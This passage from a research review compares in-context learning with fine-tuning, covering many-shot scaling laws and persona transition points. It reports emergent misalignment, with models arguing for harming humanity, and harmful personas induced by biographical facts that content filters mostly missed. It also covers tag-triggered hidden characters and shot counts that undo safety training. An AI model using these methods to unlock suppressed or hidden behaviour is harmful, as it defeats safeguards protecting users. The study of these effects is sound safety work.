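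- **A web of invented knowledge.** The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. In-context learning was moderately better overall. When the articles gave only one fact about a category, its parent category, both routes struggled to work out the rest.

Models fine-tuned on the invented articles could sometimes reverse a fact even without help. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts in the set supported the reversed one. If a model has learned that eagles have wings and that birds include eagles, it can connect eagles and birds in more than one way. The reversal curse is therefore worst for isolated facts.

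In their most useful experiment, they had a model generate rephrasings and inferences with the data in its context, then added this text to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as in-context learning on the reversed celebrity facts, and better on several other tests. The original data already implied everything in the added text, which only made the information easier to use. The weakness is in how fine-tuning uses a sparse dataset, and a trainer can largely remove it by using more computation.

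The tests used one model, now two generations old, and mostly nonsense words, which may make a long context harder to use. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the context, because the model got worse as the text grew longer. In-context learning did better than fine-tuning on those datasets despite having less material, which makes the result more convincing.

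### Patterns in strings

Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning in a different kind of test. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Ghosh, Das and colleagues taught artificial languages with strict grammars to 18 open-weight models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters.

A grammar here is a set of replacement rules. In one grammar, the symbol A10 becomes either 3 1 or 1 2 3, A11 becomes 6 5 or 6 4 5, and A12 becomes 9 8 7 or 8 7. A higher rule replaces A13 with A10, A12 and A11 in that order, or with A12, A11 and A10. So 3 1 8 7 6 5 is a correct fragment, but 3 1 8 7 6 6 is not. More layers of rules build longer strings. The models got only strings, without instructions or the rules, and had to pick up the pattern.

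Ghosh and colleagues then checked whether a model assigned lower loss to new correct strings than to strings with a single error. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct string beats a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This makes the comparison fair, because prompted and fine-tuned models can differ in raw loss for reasons unrelated to the grammar. They also used the best setting for each method, up to 50 training passes for fine-tuning and up to 16 repetitions of the examples in the prompt.

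With enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning. In-context learning scores varied much more. With up to 32 examples, which fit in every model's context window, they averaged 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families and 0.59 for Llama 3. Among models of about seven billion parameters, fine-tuning usually scored higher, by a margin that grew with the number of examples, though Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B came close to it with in-context learning. Larger and newer models were not reliably better in context. Mistral-7B did better than Mistral-12B, and Llama-2-7B did better than Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the digits with tokens that were rare in a model's training data made in-context learning much worse, although the grammar was the same.

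Fine-tuning no longer outperformed in-context learning when Ghosh and colleagues tested the models on altered versions of the grammar. Both methods did equally well on the closest variant and failed on the more distant ones. On natural-language data, fine-tuning did better on unfamiliar material too, but the researchers distrust that comparison because the models may have seen the dataset in their original training.

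They also compared how the two routes generalise by checking whether the same test strings were easy or hard for both. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew, so the two routes led to fairly similar behaviour with a few examples and less similar behaviour with more. The models had no chat training and at most 13 billion parameters, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to current products.

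These results conflict less with those of Lampinen and colleagues than they first appear to. To reverse a fact, the model only has to find a sentence that states it and turn it around, which is easy while the sentence is still in the context. To learn a grammar, the model has to extract unstated rules from regularities across hundreds of strings, and many small training steps suit that task better than one pass through a prompt. Learning a character may resemble either task. A persona described in the context is like a stated fact, while a character that the model must infer from hundreds of past replies is more like a grammar.

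### Hundreds of examples in a prompt

Long context windows raised the hope that a prompt could replace a training set. Agarwal and colleagues' *Many-shot in-context learning* (2024) and Bertsch and colleagues' *In-context learning with long-context models* (2024) were early tests of this. Lampinen and colleagues summarise them as showing that hundreds or even thousands of examples in a prompt can improve performance on difficult datasets. Ghosh and colleagues list Bertsch and colleagues' paper among the studies in which in-context learning did better than fine-tuning.

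Later accounts are less optimistic. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, cite Agarwal and colleagues for the finding that each added example helps less as the context grows. In their own tests on mathematics problems, they gave four models of moderate size, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, increasing numbers of worked problems, and accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. They also tested two Qwen models with million-token context windows, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, on up to 1,300 examples. Accuracy dropped sharply after about 900 examples in both, although the larger model held up better.

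How in-context learning compares with fine-tuning depends on the amount of data. Hu and colleagues found that three examples in the prompt matched the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on 5,000. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving while in-context learning got worse. The three-example result may reflect the task more than any learning, because the models could already do mathematics and the examples may mostly have shown them what sort of answer to write. That result is consistent with Shen and colleagues' comparison, in which fine-tuning needed far more examples than a prompt to do similar work.

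Larger commercial models may peak at a higher number of examples, and these tests don't show what that number would be. But the size of a closed product's context window is a poor measure of how much users can teach the model through a prompt, because the useful number of examples can be much smaller than the number that fits.

### Counting the gain in bits

The studies so far use different scores, so it is hard to see what kind of advantage each route has. Chlon and Huang offer a common unit, the number of bits a model saves on a new question once it has the data in its context or its weights.

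The cost of an answer in bits is the negative logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that the model gives it. An answer with probability 1/8 costs three bits, and one with probability 1/2 costs one. The gain from the data is the cost without it minus the cost with it. Chlon and Huang prove that the average gain splits into three terms:

gain = I(Q; Z) + KL(P ‖ p₀) − decoding loss

Q is the answer to the new question, and Z is whatever the model keeps of the data. For a prompt, Z is the keys and values calculated from the text, and for a fine-tune it is the new weights. I(Q; Z) is the number of bits of information Z gives about the answer. The next term is for correcting the model's prior, p₀, which is the probability the model gives each answer before it has any data. P is how often each answer occurs, and KL measures the gap between P and p₀ in bits. The decoding loss is how far the model's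 prediction falls short of the best one that could be made from Z.

Suppose an invented employee works on one of four floors, each equally likely, and a document says which. Without the document, the model gives each floor a probability of 1/8 and spreads the remaining 1/2 over irrelevant answers such as room numbers, so its loss on the right answer is three bits. Spreading all the probability evenly over the four floors would reduce the loss to two bits, so correcting the prior accounts for one bit. The document also identifies the right floor, which removes the other two.

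| | Bits stored | Correction of the prior | Decoding loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt, half the probability on the right floor | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned model that retains only "one of the top two floors" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both models now have a loss of one bit on the right answer, two bits less than before. But the prompted model has all the information and uses it poorly, while the fine-tuned model has only half the information and uses it perfectly. Better prompting or a more capable model could improve the prompted result, but only further training can improve the fine-tuned one.

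The decomposition also explains why examples with wrong labels can still help. Even a context with no information about the answer can correct the prior by showing what kinds of answer to expect, and the gain from this is at most the KL term.

It also clarifies the failure on reversed facts. A fine-tuned model that can complete the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." must store the link between her name and the film somewhere in its weights. If it still can't name the director when given the film, the fault is in decoding that link. This would explain why fine-tuning on inferences already implied by the data repaired the problem.

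The law holds for any model because it is an identity. Its proof adds and subtracts the same quantities, and it assumes only that Z comes from the data and independent chance. The law therefore sorts gains and losses but doesn't explain how models learn. The separate terms depend on how often each answer really occurs, which nobody knows for ordinary text, so outside specially designed datasets a researcher can measure the total gain but not the separate terms.

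It is also a new preprint, from October 2026, and most of its direct tests of context against weights use small models. The main test used a three-layer transformer with 104,194 parameters trained on regression problems. For language, Chlon and Huang used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They fine-tuned it on Shakespeare passages and compared it with the same model given those passages in its prompt. The fine-tuned model did better on new passages by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. Since the prompt contained the passages in full, the prompted model failed to use at least that much of the information available to it.

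### Differences that recur

In these studies, whether in-context learning or fine-tuning works better depends on the task, the model and the number of examples. The clearest recurring difference is that a model uses text more flexibly when the text is in its context than after simple fine-tuning on it. For example, it can more readily reverse a fact or combine it with another, even if the text didn't demonstrate this. This advantage is limited to what the model can infer from the text in its context, and it disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues moved to more distant grammars.

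Context and weights also have different limits on capacity. A context can hold no more than its window. Chlon and Huang tested the effect of this limit with a regression model, letting the prompted model see only the last 8 or 16 examples as the total grew to 1,024. Its gain stopped rising once the window was full, while the gain from fine-tuning rose from 0.9 bits at 32 examples to 10.7 bits at 1,024, close to the maximum of 11.5. Fine-tuning overtook prompting at 128 examples with the smaller window and at 256 with the larger. When all the examples fitted, prompting did better by 2.7 to 7.0 bits, and every training schedule they tried made the model worse. Chat models have far larger windows, but the fall in accuracy that Hu and colleagues found suggests that their effective capacity is smaller than the window.

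A prompt's effect is also less permanent than a change to the weights, because it ends when the text leaves the context window. This is a safeguard for the provider, since a user who has shifted a model's behaviour through text alone has to supply that text again each time, or rely on a saved memory to do it.

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget some of what it knew. Chlon and Huang show that new data and the original training must share the fixed number of bits in the weights. This limit is not very restrictive for a small dataset, since a billion 16-bit weights provide 16 billion bits, while 500 examples of 100 tokens contain well under a million. Forgetting in practice therefore has more to do with how training changes the weights than with a lack of room. In the celebrity test, for example, a few hundred training steps left Gemini choosing the wrong names regardless of the question.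 In the study by Bertsch and colleagues, in-context learning did better than fine-tuning, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning losing some of the model's general command of language.

A prompt does not change the weights, so it cannot cause that kind of lasting damage. It can still interfere with the model while it is in the context window. Lampinen and colleagues found that longer contexts made Gemini less accurate.

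## How behaviour shifts as examples accumulate

Most of the side-by-side tests measured a model at only a few amounts of data, but the whole curve matters for a closed product. If a hostile character became slightly more likely with each example, a provider could test ten examples and get some idea of the effect of a hundred. If the character stayed rare for thirty examples and became dominant within the next twenty, the provider would learn almost nothing from a short test. The most developed account of these curves treats each example as evidence.

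### Examples as evidence

On the Bayesian account, which Ott set beside the gradient-descent one, the context is evidence about which of the patterns learned in training the current text follows. Suppose there are only two candidates, a gloomy character and the default assistant. Before any examples, the model strongly favours the assistant, and this starting preference is the prior. Each gloomy reply in the context then shifts the odds:

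odds after = odds before × (probability of the reply from the gloomy character ÷ probability of the reply from the assistant)

Suppose the gloomy character starts at a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and is four times as likely as the assistant to write each example reply. One example raises its probability to 4%, two to 14%, three to 39%, four to 72% and five to 91%. Each example multiplies the odds by four, including the third and fourth, where the probability rises most. The log-odds start at −4.6 and rise by 1.4 with each example. This straight line in log-odds is an S-shaped curve in probability, flat near 0 and 1 and steep around one half.

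Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this into a formula for the probability of the next example after n examples:

p = (P₊^(Kn+1) · ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1) · ρ₋) / (P₊^(Kn) · ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn) · ρ₋)

Here ρ₊ is the prior of the pattern that the examples follow, and P₊ is the probability that pattern gives to a typical example. ρ₋ and P₋ are the same quantities for the alternatives. K measures how much the model learns from each example. If the gloomy character has P₊ = 0.8, the assistant has P₋ = 0.2 and K is 1, the next reply after four examples will be gloomy with probability 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.28, or about 0.63. More examples move this probability towards 0.8 but never above it.

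The main alternative was a power law, in which the gap between the model's error and a floor shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the number of examples. With α = 0.5, the gap halves each time n quadruples. In 2024, Anil and colleagues fitted power laws to results from many-shot prompts and found that enough examples could bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

Arora and colleagues compared their law with the power law, a variant of the power law that levels off at small n, and a logistic curve with no theory behind it. They trained small models from scratch on sequences from five artificial random processes, so they knew the true priors. Then they tested seven chat models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters on reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests. The table gives the average error of each law, relative to the size of the quantity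 it predicts.

| Law | Small models, whole curve | Small models, predicted from the first 5% of the curve | Chat models, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian law was the best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, which is how a provider would want to use it, but that test used only the small models. On the chat models, most of the differences between the laws were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim to prove that language models are Bayesian learners. The Bayesian account predicts an S-shaped curve, but many other mechanisms would also produce one.

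### The transition point

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a simpler formula for how likely a model is to behave like a given persona:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of shots and b is the prior, in log-odds. The term a·m is the effect of adding a vector to the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Researchers compute the vector by averaging the activations for questions followed by the persona's answers, averaging those for the same questions followed by the opposite answers, and subtracting one average from the other. The strength of the added vector is m, and a converts it into log-odds. Users of a closed product cannot add a vector, so for them m is zero.

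The exponent 1 − α comes from the power law. An ideal Bayesian learner would gain the same log-odds from each example, but in practice models gain less from each successive one. If the gain from the nth example is A/n^α, the total over N examples is roughly γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1 − α).

The transition point N* is the number of shots at which the log-odds reach zero and the behaviour is as likely as not:

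N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no push on the activations. The log-odds are then −6 + √N, and N* is 36. If fine-tuning towards the persona raises b to −3, N* falls to 9. If further safety training instead lowers b to −12, N* rises to 144. These numbers are invented to show how the three curves relate.

| Shots | b = −3 | b = −6 | b = −12 |
|---|---|---|---|
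| 0 | 4.7% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| 9 | 50% | 4.7% | 0.01% |
| 36 | 95% | 50% | 0.25% |
| 144 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 50% |

In fresh conversations, the extra safety training cuts the behaviour from about once in 400 answers to about once in 160,000, but a user needs only four times as many examples to bring it out. At 100 tokens each, the 144 examples now needed take up less than 1.5% of a one-million-token window. For N*, the number of examples needed, to reach 10,000 and fill that window, b would have to be −100.

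Lowering b alone never makes N* infinite, because the examples' contribution keeps growing while b stays fixed. But safety training could also make the model learn less from each example, which would lower γ. With b = −6, halving γ to 0.5 also moves N* to 144, and if γ fell to zero, no number of examples would be enough. A lower prior and slower learning can therefore produce the same transition point, but only a lower prior would reduce the rate in fresh conversations below 0.25%.

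### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on three open-weight chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which have seven to nine billion parameters. They used five personas, three based on antisocial personality traits and two on nihilistic views. For each persona, the model answered yes or no to whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The persona's answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the rest, so a model could not match it by always agreeing. The examples were earlier questions with the persona's answers. They tried 25 example counts from 0 to 128 and 33 strengths of push, with 100 random sets of examples for each combination.

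The four constants were fitted to the average results and checked against held-out data. On Llama, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98. For transition points, it was 0.97 on Llama and Gemma and 0.91 on Qwen. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also fitted at 0.98, but needed only a few examples to match the personas. Larger models may therefore have lower transition points, though one larger model is little evidence of a trend.

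These correlations are less impressive than they look. The held-out data used new push strengths, but the personas were the same and no context was longer than 128 shots, so the test was closer to filling gaps in a curve than to forecasting. Bigelow and colleagues also chose personas that models pick up quickly enough to show the full curve within 128 shots. For traits that the models already tended to show, the correlation fell to 0.87. The formula describes averages over many sets of examples better than individual results, and it assumes only two options, the persona or its opposite. It failed for very strong pushes, because the models' answers drifted towards chance.

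The examples also had the same format as the test, so a model that answers yes and no like a narcissist may not have taken on a narcissistic character. A change of character would show in its answers to unrelated questions. Berczi, Kim and colleagues came closer to testing this in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, using harmless biographical facts about one historical figure, written as questions and answers. As the number of facts grew, Llama 3.3 70B began to identify itself as that figure. How often it did so followed the formula's S-shaped curve, with a transition point of about six facts, and its answers to unrelated questions changed at the same time. Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the test to nine personas and thirteen models and found transition points between three and ten facts.

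A famous figure is an easy case, though, because the model already has a detailed character that fits the facts. Berczi and colleagues also tried three datasets about cities, dishes and birds from earlier fine-tuning research on weird generalisation, and up to 90 examples in the context produced essentially no shift. Adding examples does not change the model's behaviour if it has no suitable character to select, or if the examples don't favour that character.

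Ordinary text doesn't provide evidence in equal amounts either, and a long conversation is more like a story than a list of 128 matching examples. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories and rate how happy, sad or frightening each one was after every sentence. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, and how much a sentence changed them depended heavily on its content, so they would be hard to model with one constant γ.

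In the formula, each extra shot also makes the behaviour more likely, but Hu and colleagues found that accuracy can fall again as examples are added. In *AdapShot* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. Answering hard questions accurately is different from imitating a persona, but the decline is a reason not to trust the formula far beyond 128 shots.

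### Fine-tuning as a change of prior

The formula has no separate term for fine-tuning. Berczi and colleagues propose that fine-tuning acts on the same log-odds scale as context, so that a fine-tuned model starts from a different prior and then responds to examples much as before. In the worked example, fine-tuning would change b but not γ or α. The best evidence for this hypothesis comes from models that researchers fine-tuned by different amounts and then tested with examples in the context.

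Arora and colleagues fine-tuned each of their small models on data from one of the five random processes, using 1% to 100% of a reference amount, and fitted the Bayesian law again at every stage. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior a lot but hardly affected what the model had learned about the other processes. The prior swung abruptly to the process used for fine-tuning once the amount of fine-tuning passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. With enough fine-tuning, the models also became worse at predicting the other processes, which a change in b cannot represent.

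Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one of two given outputs, disturbed the models' knowledge of all five processes. Every scaling law fitted less well as this training went on.

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after chat training. Chat training lowered the prior of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the model still favoured that behaviour almost completely. This fits a change in b and gives a reason to expect transition points to stay finite after safety training. Arora and colleagues suggest that chat training may leave the model's underlying knowledge unchanged because it uses so little computation compared with pretraining. Much heavier chat training might therefore give a different result. With only two versions to compare, the experiment also can't show how b changes with the amount of training.

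### Dose curves for fine-tuning

The obvious way to measure the amount of in-context learning is to count the examples in the prompt, called shots. The amount of fine-tuning depends on the number of examples, the number of passes over them and the size of each step, all of which a trainer can change.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tracked emergent misalignment while fine-tuning 12 open-weight models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, in about 40 steps of 128 examples. They saved copies of each model during training and compared each copy with one trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both of their training runs. In the seven runs where broad misalignment appeared, the last saved copy without a significant effect came between steps 8 and 36. By then, the models had learned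 93% of the narrow coding task on average.

In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of these models, the broad change was near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. This looks like the start of an S-shaped curve that bends upward after roughly 1,000 examples. But for another model, Qwen3-235B, the last safe step was 24 in one run and 12 in the other, so the position of the bend depends partly on chance. It also depends on the subject. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice, all twelve became misaligned, and the change appeared after the models had learned only about 39% of the task.

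The number of examples alone doesn't determine how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. An N* for fine-tuning would therefore mean little without the training settings.

Two other studies avoid this problem by plotting broad change against how well the model has learned the narrow task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment usually rises by a similar amount each time the training loss halves. Changing the learning schedule had little effect.

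Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned models on a persona in one subject area and measured how often it appeared there and elsewhere. They converted both rates to a probit scale, which is similar to log-odds and turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. Plotted against each other on that scale, the two rates lay close to a straight line. Changing the training length, learning rate or weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) mostly moved a model along the line. Qwen and Llama models of various sizes shared approximately the same line.

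A single quantity that rises with training would produce a line like this, which fits the idea of fine-tuning as a movement of b. But the slope could change when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only some of the layers. When they trained only the later layers on unsafe behaviour, the model learned it strongly in the subject area, and it spread less to other areas. So for at least some fine-tuning, the broad effect depends on which weights change as well as on the amount of training.

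The line also seems inconsistent with Schreiber and Goldstein. If shorter training reduces the spread mainly by weakening the persona in its own area, it is odd that stopping early could remove the broad change with almost no loss in that area. Part of the explanation may be that probit scales stretch differences near 0% and 100%, so a small loss near the ceiling can be a large movement along the line. On a line with slope 1, a fall from 99.9% to 93% in the trained area would go with a fall from 20% to under 1% elsewhere.

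*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on these curves. Narrow fine-tuning also produced misalignment in its experiments, but the amount depended on minor features of the data. A handful of good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but a difference in response length explained most of that effect. The study also found no reproducible transition in the model's internal representations before the misalignment began. A curve of misalignment against training steps may therefore partly reflect surface features such as response length.

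*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), which studied only fine-tuning, found that accuracy on ordinary tasks grows as a power of the number of training examples, more predictably in mathematics and coding than in following instructions. The many-shot curves also follow power laws, but two power laws can have very different exponents and starting points, so the similarity doesn't show that a hundred examples in a prompt do as much as a hundred in training.

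### Both routes on the same model

Few studies vary the amount of data for both in-context learning and fine-tuning. The cleanest numbers come from *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), which compared examples in the prompt with three kinds of gradient training on a fixed set of test questions: training with Adam, a standard optimiser; LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights; and training a rank-1 change to the weights.

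| Examples | In the prompt | Adam | LoRA | Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.7% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 77.3% |
| 16 | 89.3% | 86.3% | 87.9% | 88.4% |
| 32 | 89.6% | 90.5% | 89.8% | 88.6% |

Prompting and fine-tuning scaled similarly here. Prompting was ahead at four examples but had almost stopped improving by 16, and by 32 fine-tuning with Adam or LoRA was slightly ahead. Prompting and the best training method differed by no more than about one percentage point at every example count. These results cover only accuracy on short tasks with up to 32 examples.

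In Hu and colleagues' experiment, three examples in a prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000, a ratio of more than 1,600 to one. The ratios are too far apart for it to be a general law that prompting and fine-tuning need a similar number of examples to have the same effect.

*InterviewSim* (2026) used interviews to make Qwen3-8B imitate particular people, either with 100 examples in the context or with LoRA training on about 1,375 examples per person, repeated three times. Fine-tuning scored slightly higher on personality similarity (77.8% against 74.8%) but contradicted the person's real answers more often (16.6% of cases against 13.8%). On personality, 100 examples in the context came close to the result of training on about 14 times as many. The comparison covers only one number of examples per method, so it can't show how the two methods differ as examples accumulate.

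Berczi and colleagues tested characters directly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using both in-context facts and fine-tuning. With facts in the context, the share of answers that identified with the historical figure rose along an S-shaped curve and levelled off at about 90% within a few dozen facts. When they fine-tuned the model on 90 facts, the share was 71% after two passes over the data and 99% after five. The amounts are in the same broad range, but the first is counted in facts and the second in passes, so the experiment doesn't show how many facts in the context equal one pass. They also found that contrary examples in the context undo the persona less well after more passes, as expected if b grows.

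Berczi and colleagues list jointly fitting the effects of fine-tuning and in-context examples as future work. This would require fine-tuning copies of one model by different amounts and testing each with the same range of shots. If fine-tuning only moves the prior, plotting each copy's log-odds against N^(1−α) will give parallel lines. If the slopes differ, fine-tuning has also changed how much the model learns from each example, and a transition point measured on the original model will not reliably predict the transition points of the others.

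## Experiments that change a model's character by context and by fine-tuning

Measuring the effects of fine-tuning and context on one scale assumes that both bring out the same character. A model that gives a historical figure's name when asked who it is may have adopted his opinions too, or may have changed in no other way. Researchers first documented broad changes of character in models fine-tuned on data that seemed far too narrow to cause them.

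### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, on about 6,000 coding answers with security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code but also began giving hostile answers to unrelated questions, including dangerous advice and arguments for wiping out humanity. Copies trained on secure code did not give such hostile answers.

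About 20% of the model's answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with only 6% of its answers to 48 preregistered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how the model behaves in general.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions get worse. The misaligned models in *An Emergent Mirage* likewise showed no strong change on a standard set of harmful requests. A safety check that only counts refusals could therefore miss this kind of misalignment.

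Later studies produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Training a single rank-1 adapter, one small fixed change to the weights, was enough.

One explanation is that narrow training strengthens a character that the model already contains. Someone who writes flawed code without telling anyone is careless or malicious, so training a model to write such code may also make it more likely to take on that kind of character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this idea by fine-tuning models on answers from an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating character in one subject, then questioning them about others, such as health, careers and car maintenance. The traits carried over, although evil carried over less strongly than the other two.

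Some researchers attribute the effect to the intent that the training data implies, and others to properties of the training process. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), nobody can yet test these explanations against each other, because each rests on a different combination of models, data and training settings.

### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the GPT-4o result. Their model trained on insecure code did worse than a copy trained on secure code, by 23 percentage points on deception, 20 on a test of common falsehoods and 13 on their own set of 240 unfinished sentences.

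Their 12 open-weight models were much less consistent. After fine-tuning on insecure code, two became broadly misaligned in both runs and three others in one run, and the effect grew with model size (a correlation of 0.67). Reckless medical advice misaligned all 12, but this partly reflects the test questions, since a model that has learned to be reckless about patients will naturally do badly on questions about harm and safety.

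Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark that tries to remove this overlap. By their definition, a model trained to give bad medical advice is not emergently misaligned just because it gives more bad medical advice. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. For each model, they excluded items on the subject it was trained on. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control copy on the same prompts with good answers. The control copies hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the shift in behaviour, not fine-tuning itself.

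Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could behave quite differently. They cite earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice gave harmful recommendations. Equal misalignment rates therefore don't show that fine-tuning and context have brought out the same character. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so their results don't show how much these profiles vary between runs.

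*An Emergent Mirage* used one model, Qwen2.5-14B, and 6,000 pairs of risky and safe financial answers. Answer length explained most of the apparent cure for the model's misalignment. The realigned model also seemed to resist further misalignment, but the researchers could misalign it again once they matched the lengths of the answers, so the resistance came from the data too.

### Weird generalisation

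In late 2025, Betley and colleagues found that harmless training data can also change a model's character. Training on archaic names for birds led a model to answer as though it lived in the 1800s. Another dataset consisted of facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, daily habits and favourite music. No single fact identified him and none was political, but the fine-tuned model took on his persona, which changed its answers to questions about ethics and everyday life.

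Berczi, Kim and colleagues repeated the biographical experiment on GPT-4.1 and used the same facts in their in-context tests.

### The same facts in the context

Berczi and colleagues put up to 32 of the facts, written as questions and answers, before each test question. Five test questions were about identity, such as the model's name and year of birth. Another five were open-ended questions from research on emergent misalignment, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times, each time in a new conversation. A smaller model judged whether the identity matched and scored the alignment of the other answers from 0 to 100.

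The paper reports two figures for how far Llama 3.3 70B's alignment score fell as the model switched identity. In the summary, the score drops from about 92 to 53, but in the main text it falls to between 20 and 30 with 32 facts. GPT-4.1 claimed the identity in at most about 90% of answers, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. So a model can give a character's name in nearly all its answers while moving much less towards the character's values.

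The fall was also smaller on a broader set of 38 questions about everyday life, science, ethics and AI, where Llama's score went from about 91 to 74. Many of these questions, particularly those about AI and society, hardly distinguish Hitler from the default assistant. On the emergent misalignment questions within the set, the score fell to about 68. The choice of questions therefore affects the measured size of the change as much here as in the fine-tuning studies.

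A model's susceptibility depended on the character. In the *Terminator* films, the machine is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. With a prefix setting the scene in 1984, about 44% of GPT-4.1's answers were evil after a single example, and the share levelled off at 70% to 79%. Llama reached only about 30% with 32 examples, although it had taken on the Hitler persona more readily. With the 1995 prefix, both models stayed between 2% and 8%.

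In their later tests of nine personas, Kim and colleagues found that models fully adopted the harmless ones with almost no misalignment, while models given harmful ones voiced those characters' characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. The fall in alignment therefore comes from the particular character, not from the extra text or from simply adopting a character. Content filters flagged only 3% of the biographical prompts, compared with 24% to 33% of direct instructions to be the same figure.

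### Datasets that change the character only in training

Not every dataset works both in context and through fine-tuning. Even 90 examples about cities, dishes or birds in the prompt left the model's character unchanged. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can bring out a character only if the model's original training data represents it well.

They reason that one broad explanation can be more likely than many narrow ones combined. Suppose a model treats each odd answer in the prompt as a separate exception to its usual behaviour, and each exception has a probability of one in ten. Six odd answers then have a probability of one in a million. If a single character would give all six answers and has a prior probability of one in a million, the two explanations are equally likely, and from the seventh such answer the character is more likely. These numbers are invented to put the switch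 at six facts, as in Llama.

The narrow rule "use old names for birds" explains every example in the bird-name data. The broader idea of a speaker from the 1800s explains them no better, so adding more examples gives it no advantage. By the same argument, fine-tuning on bird names should not change the rest of the model's character, but it did. Fine-tuning may favour broad explanations more than in-context learning does, or 90 examples in context may have been too few. For now, this is the clearest case of a character that researchers have produced by fine-tuning but not by context.

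There is better evidence that the original training data affects which characters a model favours. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in a series of scenarios. Adding documents about AI systems that behaved well, about 1% of the text, cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. After identical chat training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful and harmless assistant, the rates were 34% without the added documents and 9% with them. The study covers only the character of an AI assistant, so it supports the explanation for historical figures indirectly.

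### A character behind a trigger

Betley and colleagues had also trained models to take on a character only when the prompt contains a trigger. Berczi and colleagues reproduced this in context. They mixed biographical facts about a historical figure with an equal number of answers an ordinary AI assistant would give, such as that it has no birthplace, and put formatting tags around the biographical facts only. When a test question had the same tags, the model claimed the historical identity nearly 100% of the time. Without the tags, it stayed closer to the default assistant. Tagging the assistant's answers instead reversed the pattern, so the model had learned to associate the tags with whichever character they marked. When the tags mark the biographical facts, a test with only untagged questions could therefore miss the historical character.

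### Undoing a fine-tuned character

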